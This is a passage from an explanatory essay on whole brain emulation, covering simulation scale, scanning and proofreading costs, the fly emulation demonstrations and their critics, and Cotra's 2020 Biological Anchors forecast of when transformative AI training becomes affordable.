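| Cat-scale visual cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 × 10^11 | 147,456 processors |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 4.8 × 10^13 | 14,012 graphics processors |
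| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 2.6 × 10^10 | 145,728 nodes |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 10^14 | 18,432 nodes |

None of these simulations used the measured wiring of the brain it represents. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain mapped down to synapses are each about a cubic millimetre, so software had to generate the rest of the wiring from statistics.

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland prioritised detail over size. In 2015 it published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The neurons had realistic branches and ion channels, and an algorithm determined where they connected. According to the project's *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones*, the team later grew artificial axons mathematically to produce wiring for a whole mouse brain. This wiring can reproduce a species' general pattern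 of connections, but it contains nothing a particular animal has learned. A simulated piece of cortex with no body also can't show whether the model would produce an animal's behaviour.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) collects several large early simulations, which ran much slower than real time. A rat-sized network of 58 million neurons took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity at 7.2 spikes per neuron. A cat-scale model ran about 643 times slower than real time when its neurons averaged one spike per second, and the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate.

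In 2024, Lu and colleagues simulated a model with as many neurons as the human brain. According to the LessWrong essay, the model used simplified neurons and ran at about 1/120 of real time. It had just over a quarter of the synapses in the essay's own hypothetical emulation, which is supposed to run in real time, with more complex neurons, on a similar number of chips. Those chips would be newer and faster, but the comparison gives some idea of how much the software would have to improve.

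The mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku returned to biophysically detailed neurons. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for it, under 2% of the 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Fugaku could reach in 2020. The simulation covered only the cortex, which has perhaps an eighth of the neurons in a mouse brain.

CerebroSim, from September 2026, has the most synapses of the four. It ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and used magnetic resonance imaging to set the number of neurons in each of about 20,000 small regions and the strength of the connections between regions. Within those limits, the software drew the connections at random. The simulation used integrate-and-fire neurons. The run sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Feng and colleagues don't state how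 much brain time they simulated, so the slowdown can't be calculated from the running times they give.

One of their techniques saves memory by not storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program regenerates that neuron's connections from a random seed, which produces the same connections every time. In a test on part of the model, this and a compressed index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works because the model's synapses are random and never change. It would not work for a scanned brain, whose synapses no seed can reproduce, or for any model that learns.

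To show what the model does, Feng and colleagues present the firing of 5,638 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch, under settings meant to represent a normal brain and one with epilepsy. The two patterns look different. The model has no task to perform, and the researchers acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match brain scans.

Speed is much less of an obstacle for small networks. Senk (2026) reviews the race to simulate a 2014 model that includes every neuron and synapse beneath less than one square millimetre of cortical surface. The fastest simulation listed in the microcircuit-pd14-model project's *Performance benchmarking* runs about 20 times faster than real time on 35 programmable circuit boards. The model's wiring, too, represents a typical piece of cortex rather than a specific one.

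## Scanning and emulating a brain, and when it could be done

All human-scale simulations so far have used wiring generated by software, so none of them contains anything a person learned. An emulation has to start from a real brain. It requires both scanning and functionalization, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats as largely separate problems. Scanning means reading out which neurons connect to which in a particular brain, and how strongly. Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience.

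To emulate a brain, researchers would have to:

1. record the activity of neurons in living animals;
2. preserve a brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place;
3. cut the brain into very thin slices, or swell it;
4. image all of it under microscopes;
5. trace every neuron through the images with software;
6. correct the software's mistakes;
7. find the rules and fit them to the recordings;
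8. run the model in a simulated body and compare it with the animal.

### Slicing, swelling and imaging

Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. For electron microscopy, technicians cut the preserved tissue into slices about 30 nanometres thick and image them at a resolution of roughly 10 nanometres, fine enough to make out single synapses. A cubic millimetre of tissue contains 10^15 10-nanometre cubes. At one byte per cube, a scan of a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain takes up half an exabyte (10^18 bytes is one exabyte). Zanichelli and colleagues allow about one exabyte for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human one, though compression software has shrunk such images by up to 128 times.

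An emulation needs very little of this image data. The LessWrong essay allows about 100 bits to describe each synapse, including its position, type and strength. That comes to roughly 2 petabytes for a human brain, about a millionth the size of the images.

Electron microscopes show shapes but very little chemistry. Two synapses with different receptor proteins can look identical even though they behave differently. Expansion microscopy can show these proteins. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original width. Light microscopes can't resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, but after the swelling even synapses are large enough to see. Fluorescent antibodies can then mark four to six kinds of protein at a time, or up to 20 with repeated staining.

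The table gives the essay's estimates of how long each method would take to scan a human brain. A microscope-year is the work one microscope does in a year.

| Method | Tissue per microscope-year | Microscope-years for a human brain | Rough cost of equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscopy | 6 mm³ | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion, as demonstrated | 1.3 mm³ | 900,000 | not estimated |
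| Expansion with faster optics | 75 mm³ | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The electron microscopy figures assume that 20 machines can scan a mouse brain in four years. Nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution, although the essay describes it as already done. The last row is even more speculative, because it combines the resolution of one existing system with the speed of another, whose images are so far too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could build such a microscope, scanning a human brain in a year would take 16,000 of them and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

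### Tracing and proofreading

After imaging, software follows each neuron from slice to slice. Sometimes it breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons into one, and people have to look through the images to find these errors. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. A mouse neuron is much bigger and has more branches, and can take 40 hours or more.

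This made proofreading the largest expense in mapping a brain. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million, proofreading it would cost $7 to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. The proofreading estimate may have been too low, since it works out to only $100 to $300 per neuron, while Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000.

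In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how much the result looks like a real neuron, judging by its branches, curves and proportions. According to Schons, this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would bring the Wellcome Trust's figure down to between $90 million and $260 million. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make the tracing itself easier. It gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which antibodies stain in different colours.

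Schons now thinks researchers could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures are far below the 2023 estimate, but they depend on methods that nobody has yet used on a whole mammalian brain.

The cost of mapping each neuron has already fallen a long way. The first map of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million for all 302. Recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about $14 per neuron for a mouse and about one cent for a human. If human neurons cost as much to map as mouse neurons do now, the cost would have to fall nearly 100,000-fold to reach the human target.

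### Why wiring is not enough

A complete wiring diagram doesn't determine how a brain behaves. How strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires depend on transmitters, receptors and ion channels, and electron microscopes reveal little about any of these. Even a simple model of one neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters. Modellers can't read these from the scan, so they usually adjust them until the model's activity matches recordings from a living animal.

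Recordings can also leave the answer open. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C, and in every recording A and B fire together just before C does. A model with a strong connection from A and a weak one from B fits the data as well as a model with the strengths reversed. Their predictions differ only when A or B fires without the other. To test which model is right, an experimenter has to make one of them fire alone, for example with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Zanichelli and colleagues want many more experiments of this kind, because several models often fit the same passive recordings.

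Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with every spike visible. Researchers have reached about 80% coverage in zebrafish larvae, but the usual method tracks calcium inside the cells and is too slow to show individual spikes in many types of neuron. In worms, they have recorded about half the neurons when the animal can't move and less than a third when it crawls. Crawling worms are harder to record because they swing their heads nearly twice their own width every second and twist into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

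In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Sampling all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second, 700 times as many. Sampling a human brain at the same rate would take 17 trillion. In his guide, Schons says robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if it comes at all.

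Anyone emulating a mammal will therefore probably have to work out how its neurons behave from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue. Researchers plan to learn how structure relates to activity in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger ones. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Much of the case for human emulation depends on it, because imaging more tissue can't replace the missing recordings of neural activity.

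### Frozen synapses

Most brain models keep their synaptic strengths fixed. A stimulus can set off activity that may last for a while, but the network is unchanged once the activity dies away, so it has learned nothing. The LessWrong essay suggests that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer.

Synapses change on several timescales. The more detailed models already include changes that last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, while new synapses form and old ones disappear over days or weeks. The slower the change, the less researchers know about the molecules that control it.

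The slow changes are especially hard to measure. To see how a synapse changes over a day, researchers would have to image it twice, a day apart, but both high-resolution methods destroy the tissue the first time. Researchers can measure synapses repeatedly in a dish and have equations that reproduce what happens there, but nobody knows whether the same equations hold in a brain that is functioning normally.

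Small chemical differences can substantially alter learning. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, as does lack of sleep. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The essay concludes that the fast behaviour of neurons is fairly robust, but that an error in the rules for how neurons change might produce a recognisable person with a different personality and way of learning. The comparison with tissue loss is a little unfair, because tissue is lost in one place, whereas slightly wrong equations would affect all 86 billion neurons and might do more harm.

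One way to find the rules would be to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways, and then destroy them to see what had changed. The essay's rough estimate is $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. The cost might only have to be paid once, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules their neurons follow.

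### Worms and fish

The worm is the oldest test of how well a model can be built from a wiring map. Biologists now have about ten complete maps of its nervous system, and the essay names BAAIWorm, a model from China, as the most advanced simulation of a whole animal in 2026. BAAIWorm connects the worm's neurons to a simulated body and surroundings and reproduces basic crawling. Its synapses don't change, and it doesn't represent any individual worm.

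Critics of emulation often point out that four decades of wiring data on the worm have produced little. Schons replies that the worm is a misleading example because its movement makes its neurons hard to record. That is a fair defence of the modellers, but it also means that wiring, where most of the recent progress has been, was never the main obstacle.

Zebrafish larvae may provide a better test. They have about 100,000 neurons and transparent bodies, so researchers can observe activity in most of the brain through a microscope. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva while it responded to various tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. The project took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

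The team released the recordings in March 2025 as the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, or ZAPBench. A program is given a stretch of past activity and must predict what each neuron does next. The first entries used only the activity recordings. Once the wiring diagram is ready, which the researchers expected in 2026, others can test how much it improves the predictions. Accurate predictions would still fall short of emulation, since a program can predict ordinary activity well without being able to predict what would happen if someone switched a neuron off.

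### The fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. The same year, Shiu and colleagues built a running model of the brain from integrate-and-fire neurons connected according to the map. They used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether its synapses excite or inhibit other cells. By Schons's count the model has about 127,000 neurons, or 91% of the total, so it qualifies as a whole-brain model under the 90% threshold but not the 95% one.

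To test the model, the researchers stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which other neurons fired. It accurately predicted which neurons respond to taste and are needed for a fly to start feeding. They did the same for the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. The model's firing also matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* claims that the model predicted the simulated fly's movements with 95% accuracy, but the 2024 model had no body, so the figure can't refer to movements.

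This is good evidence that wiring reveals a lot about function, at least for short reflexes. Lappalainen and colleagues added to this evidence with a model of the fly's visual system. They fixed its connections according to the map, trained the remaining settings on a visual task, and found that its activity matched recordings from dozens of experiments. But feeding and grooming are among the simplest things a fly does. Most of the model brain used in the feeding test was silent during it, and that model doesn't fly, court or learn.

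In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The team had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body, and the two took turns:

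1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activates matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the instruction for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

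A real fly has over 1,000 of these command neurons, but Eon used only a few, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly those should affect the body. NeuroMechFly already had controllers trained to imitate how flies walk, so the brain model never had to coordinate six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do much of that coordination, and the demonstration included none of them. Eon described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative", since it hardly affected what the simulated fly did, and acknowledged that learning was largely missing.

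*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the entire connectome were replaced by a few simple rules telling the body to groom when there was dust, feed when there was sugar and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further and suggests that even random signals could produce convincing behaviour, because the body's controllers would smooth them into steps. Both argue from the system's design and don't test the replacement. They still show that the video is weak evidence, because an observer can't tell from it whether the brain model contributed anything that a much simpler program couldn't.

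Carboncopies, which promotes research on emulation, would test a brain model by its internal activity. For example, a fly has a group of neurons that works as a compass, and a faithful model should show the same pattern of activity as it turns. Even some of Eon's allies objected to its announcement. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

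A map of a male fly's nervous system, described by Berg and colleagues in 2025, should help with one of the gaps. It covers the nerve cord as well as the brain and has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. By mid-September 2026, people were using it to make videos of fly brains apparently playing video games. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the videos with available source code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had been overtrained on a single song and didn't work on others.

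### Mice and people

Researchers have mapped only samples of mammalian brains. The largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, roughly 0.2% of the brain. Researchers recorded activity in the same tissue before scanning it, so it is especially useful for studying how wiring relates to function. But software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. A programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a full map by 2033.

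The largest human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains some 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully proofread 104. Experts who corrected its tracing spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours of work.

A human emulation would also be hard to check. Nobody will have a complete recording of the person's brain activity to compare it with, and if the scan missed an important protein, researchers could not go back and measure it. They would probably want to emulate several mice first, and perhaps monkeys, to find out what a scan has to include.

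### When it could happen

In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, said he would have a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. His prediction was badly wrong. Later forecasters have given wider ranges and explained more of their reasoning.

Anders Sandberg estimated when brain emulation would arrive using a Monte Carlo model, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs many times and collects the results. His median date was 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. Such a model is useful because emulation needs several things at once, including scanning, an understanding of neurons and enough computing power, and the slowest one sets the date. If each of these three had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the probability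 of having all three by then would be only 12.5%. But the result is only as good as the inputs, which are mostly guesses for functionalization.

Schons expects an accurate model of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, within three to eight years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of such a project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If it succeeds, Schons's optimistic estimate is that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take another ten years and the human one another 20 to 50, which would delay it to nearly 2100 at the latest.

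Some of his figures are consistent only if costs keep falling. He calculates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, more than his estimate for the entire emulation. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not be copies of any one person.

The LessWrong essay largely accepts these dates and concludes that emulation is unlikely to come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The essay also suggests that Schons means a model with fixed synapses, which would push a learning emulation even later, but this is doubtful because Schons lists changes in wiring among the requirements for any viable emulation. The essay's conclusion doesn't depend on this reading, since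 even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is some 20 years away.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. If governments or companies spent anything like what they spend on AI on this work, the slicing, imaging and tracing would go much faster. The effect on functionalization is harder to predict because researchers don't yet know which measurements they need.

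### What emulation can tell a forecaster

The strongest point in favour of emulation is that it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in *The Age of Em* (2016). A programmer who writes an emulator for an old computer can run its software without knowing how the software works, and Hanson thought the same could be true of brains. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap likewise presented emulation as a hard engineering problem with a clear goal, which extensions of existing technology might solve. Hanson also expected emulations to arrive before human-level AI of other kinds, because progress towards the latter was slow. That looks much less likely after the rapid advance of language models, but his argument that a brain could be emulated without being understood doesn't depend on that forecast.

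If the argument is right, a forecaster has a reason to believe that human-level AI is possible even if every current method fails. A working emulation would itself be a program that thinks at a human level, so for any year:

probability of human-level AI ≥ probability of a working human emulation

Taken at face value, Sandberg's median implies at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2064. This is useful only to forecasters whose other evidence suggests a lower chance by that date, not to those who already expect AGI in the 2030s.

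The bound is also looser than it looks. A generic model that can't learn would not satisfy it, because it couldn't do most of a person's work. Even an emulation that worked properly might have little economic effect. By the LessWrong essay's estimates, the first ones would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human for the same amount of thinking. The first emulation could therefore arrive well before affordable AI of this kind.

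Emulation research might also speed up the development of other kinds of AI. Someone who discovered how the brain stores memories, or how it learns from so few examples, could build that into an ordinary AI system long before anyone finished an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that a project that solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would mainly speed up AI. Schons sees much the same possibility as a benefit and hopes brain models will help engineers find and reuse solutions that evolution has already produced.

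It is unclear how much this would matter. The fly's wiring has been available since 2024, and so far researchers have mostly used it to model flies. Language models were developed without any such map. But if neuroscience turns out to hold the missing ideas, brain-inspired AI will probably come before brain emulation.

Progress in AI also affects the date of emulation, as PATHFINDER shows. Schons doubts that it will speed up the whole process much, because so many steps involve handling tissue and can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. The LessWrong essay estimates how long the remaining work would take after AGI had automated the rest. Finding and checking the rules for neurons would take 3 to 12 months, since each batch of cells needs one to three months to mature. Testing on mice would add two to four months, and scanning a human another two to four. The total is 7 to 20 months,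 if nothing goes badly wrong. The estimate also depends on a great deal of equipment, because a three-month scan would need about 64,000 of the fast microscopes, which nobody has built yet.

A forecaster can't treat emulation and other AI as independent chances of reaching human-level intelligence. Rapid progress in AI would make emulation possible sooner, but probably not soon enough for it to arrive first. If AI progressed slowly, emulation would be the more important route, but its researchers would have weaker tools for tracing neurons and working out how they behave.

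## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train a system that can do what a brain does. People who expect other kinds of AI to arrive before brain emulation need this estimate, because a date for emulation is of little use to them. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra defined this measurably as a tenfold rise in economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%.

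A biological anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime, used as a starting point for estimating how much compute the training would take. Cotra used six anchors and gave each a probability. She circulated the work as a draft, and wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had concentrated on the structure while many of the numbers were still in flux.

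### When a training run becomes affordable

The model has two halves, which *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out. One is an estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The other is a forecast of when that much compute will be within reach. In a given year Y, somebody can afford the training run if:

C / A(Y) ≤ D(Y) × S(Y)

C is the training compute needed with 2020 methods, in FLOP. A(Y) is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced that amount since 2020. D(Y) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and S(Y) is the number of dollars somebody is willing to spend on a single training run.

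C is very uncertain, so Cotra represented it with a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude. The result for each year is the share of the distribution that meets the condition. Strictly, this is the probability that the training run is affordable, not that anyone has carried it out. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck. Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this leaves out the need to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter, which could prove prohibitively difficult.

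For hardware, Cotra took 10^17 FLOP per dollar as an optimistic figure for 2020 and set a ceiling of 10^24 for the rest of the century. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and that cost to double every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output. She based this limit on a comparison with large national programmes of the past. She supposed that a country might spend 1% of its output on transformative AI each year for five years, and that the final training run would account for a fifth of the total, which is 5% of one year's output.

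### From brain FLOP/s to training FLOP

Three of the six anchors treat a transformative model as a much larger version of the neural networks that existed in 2020. Together they have 65% of the weight. They use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, H is the length of one training sample in subjective seconds, and K·P^α is the number of samples, which grows with the number of parameters, P. A subjective second is the amount of work a model does that corresponds to one second of work by a person. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of text, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, so GPT-3 had about 3,000 subjective years of training.

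To estimate F, Cotra started from Carlsmith's figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She multiplied it by ten in case AI designs are less efficient than brains, which gives 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

Cotra derived the number of parameters from F. In most neural networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per input. She expected a transformative model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4, and take 100 to 250 milliseconds to react. Synapses, which can be thought of as analogous to parameters, receive 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Multiplying FLOP per input by inputs per second gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, towards the upper end, because developers would try to limit the number of parameters to save on training data. Dividing 10^16 by 30 gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters,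 slightly more than some estimates of the number of synapses in the brain and fewer than others.

Cotra extrapolated the number of samples from how much data existing networks of different sizes needed. Her central values were 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. With an exponent of 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many samples.

A calculation with a horizon of 8.8 hours shows how the pieces fit together:

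1. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 samples, or about 6.5 × 10^14.
2. Each sample lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 subjective seconds.
3. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, one sample takes about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP.
4. All the samples together take about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

This is only an illustration, because Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of single values. Her median for this case is about a seventh as large, at 3 × 10^34. In the example, the model would go through some 650 billion subjective years of experience, so developers would have to run it far faster than human speed. For the longest horizons, Cotra expected that the model would have to process thousands of inputs a second.

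### Horizon length

H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour helped. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately, so its horizon is about a second. If a model spends two subjective years trying to prove a theorem and a person then judges the result, the horizon could be two years.

Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She divided the range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale.

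| Anchor | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 |

The case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, whereas DeepMind's program AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, because it would have to take over unfamiliar jobs or do original research. She doubted that anyone could design such an efficient learning method by hand, so developers would have to use ordinary training to find a model that contains one, an approach known as meta-learning.

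Cotra took horizons of months or years as a natural default because it can take that long to tell whether one model learns better than another. Both models must first learn something, and hard skills take people months or years to learn. Natural selection involved a similar delay, since it favoured animals that learned well only through the number of offspring they raised, and a generation lasted months or years.

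She also gave several reasons why the effective horizon might be much shorter. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. A long piece of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn separately. Skills learned over minutes may carry over to tasks that take days. Some long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from very few examples. Games of Dota 2 last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program trained with a horizon of about two minutes and learned to beat people. Its quick reactions in combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

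Many useful jobs might need only short horizons. To automate customer service calls, developers could train a model on general text, then on transcripts of real calls, and then adjust it using customer ratings. Learning to write sensible English would probably be a significant part of the work, and a model can practise that one word at a time. Cotra guessed that short-horizon training could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient, though this would fall well short of transforming the economy.

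Estimates of training compute depend heavily on the mix of short and long tasks, as a simple model shows. Suppose the horizons run from one second to 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, in steps of ten. A fraction q of the training samples has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on, until all the samples left have the longest. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. Training compute is proportional to the average horizon, so lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the estimate by a factor of about 150,000, and no experiment in 2020 could determine q. Cotra found that differing intuitions about horizon length explained much of the disagreement among the people she spoke to.

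### The lifetime and genome anchors

The lifetime anchor assumes that training a model takes roughly as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

Cotra did not think 10^24 FLOP would be enough, even if a human lifetime was the right starting point. GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and still couldn't do most language-based jobs. Evolution may also give babies a head start, such as a rough grasp of faces or of how objects move. She raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP, and described the size of the adjustment as somewhat arbitrary.

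She then adjusted for the fact that no company had yet trained a transformative model. If 10^23 FLOP were enough, a company would probably have done it already, since training AlphaStar had used that much and cost about $1 million. She ruled out everything below 10^23 and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, by less for larger values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and hardly affected the others.

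The correction assumes that companies would recognise a profitable opportunity and act on it quickly. This is reasonable for amounts of compute close to what they had already used. It is weaker near 10^27 FLOP, which would have cost $10 billion in 2020, because a company might hesitate to risk so much on an untested idea.

The genome anchor starts from the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains rather than directly through all possible brains, so a model might need only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters' worth of training data. Cotra combined this figure with the same 10^16 FLOP per subjective second as before and horizons of 1 to 32 years, and got a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

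She doubted that researchers could soon design a network of this kind, because each parameter would need to do millions of operations per step rather than 1 to 100. She found another reading more plausible, in which the genome roughly indicates how many long-horizon samples an ordinary network needs, and the rest of the training uses short-horizon samples.

Cotra checked both readings against a smaller task, learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With 3 billion parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, the neural-network formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Unsurprisingly, nobody had spent that much on such a system. With one sample for each byte of the genome, the cost would be less than $3 million. Researchers had tried with little success to build systems that learn this way, which she took as substantial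 evidence against the genome anchor. The failures could also have had other causes, such as poor training tasks.

### Algorithmic progress

Cotra expected the training compute needed for a transformative model to halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total reduction this century at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold, with higher caps for anchors that required more compute.

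Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best of them needed one forty-fourth as much, which corresponds to a halving about every 16 months, based on six networks and one task.

She assumed slower progress than this for transformative AI, because an improvement in image classification might not carry over to a transformative model. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, before the total compute fell by half. She acknowledged massive room for judgment in the size of this adjustment. The assumption affects every anchor, and later measurements of algorithmic progress cast doubt on it.

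### The weights and the date

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Halving time | Largest gain by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | about 100 times |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | about 100 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | about 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | about 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | about 10,000 times |
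| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | about 100,000 times |
| None of these | 10% | higher still | | |

The weights are Cotra's judgments. She thought there was about an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, although she could see how somebody might put the chance at a third. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

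The medium-horizon anchor has the most influence on the median date. It has the largest weight, and the cheaper anchors have 35% between them, the same as the costlier ones and the last row combined. Its median can therefore be used to see roughly where the date comes from. Suppose that the number of FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the same rate as spending:

1. By 2040, the required compute has halved ten times, from 3 × 10^34 to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, and reached its limit.
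2. By 2045, a dollar buys about 10^20 FLOP, a thousand times more than in 2020.
3. By 2045, spending on the largest training run has doubled eight times, from $1 billion to $256 billion.
4. Multiplying the last two figures gives 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP, almost enough.

On the same assumptions about spending and hardware prices, the short-horizon median becomes affordable in about 2037 and the long-horizon median in about 2063. Lengthening the horizon from half a minute to a year thus delays the date by about 25 years.

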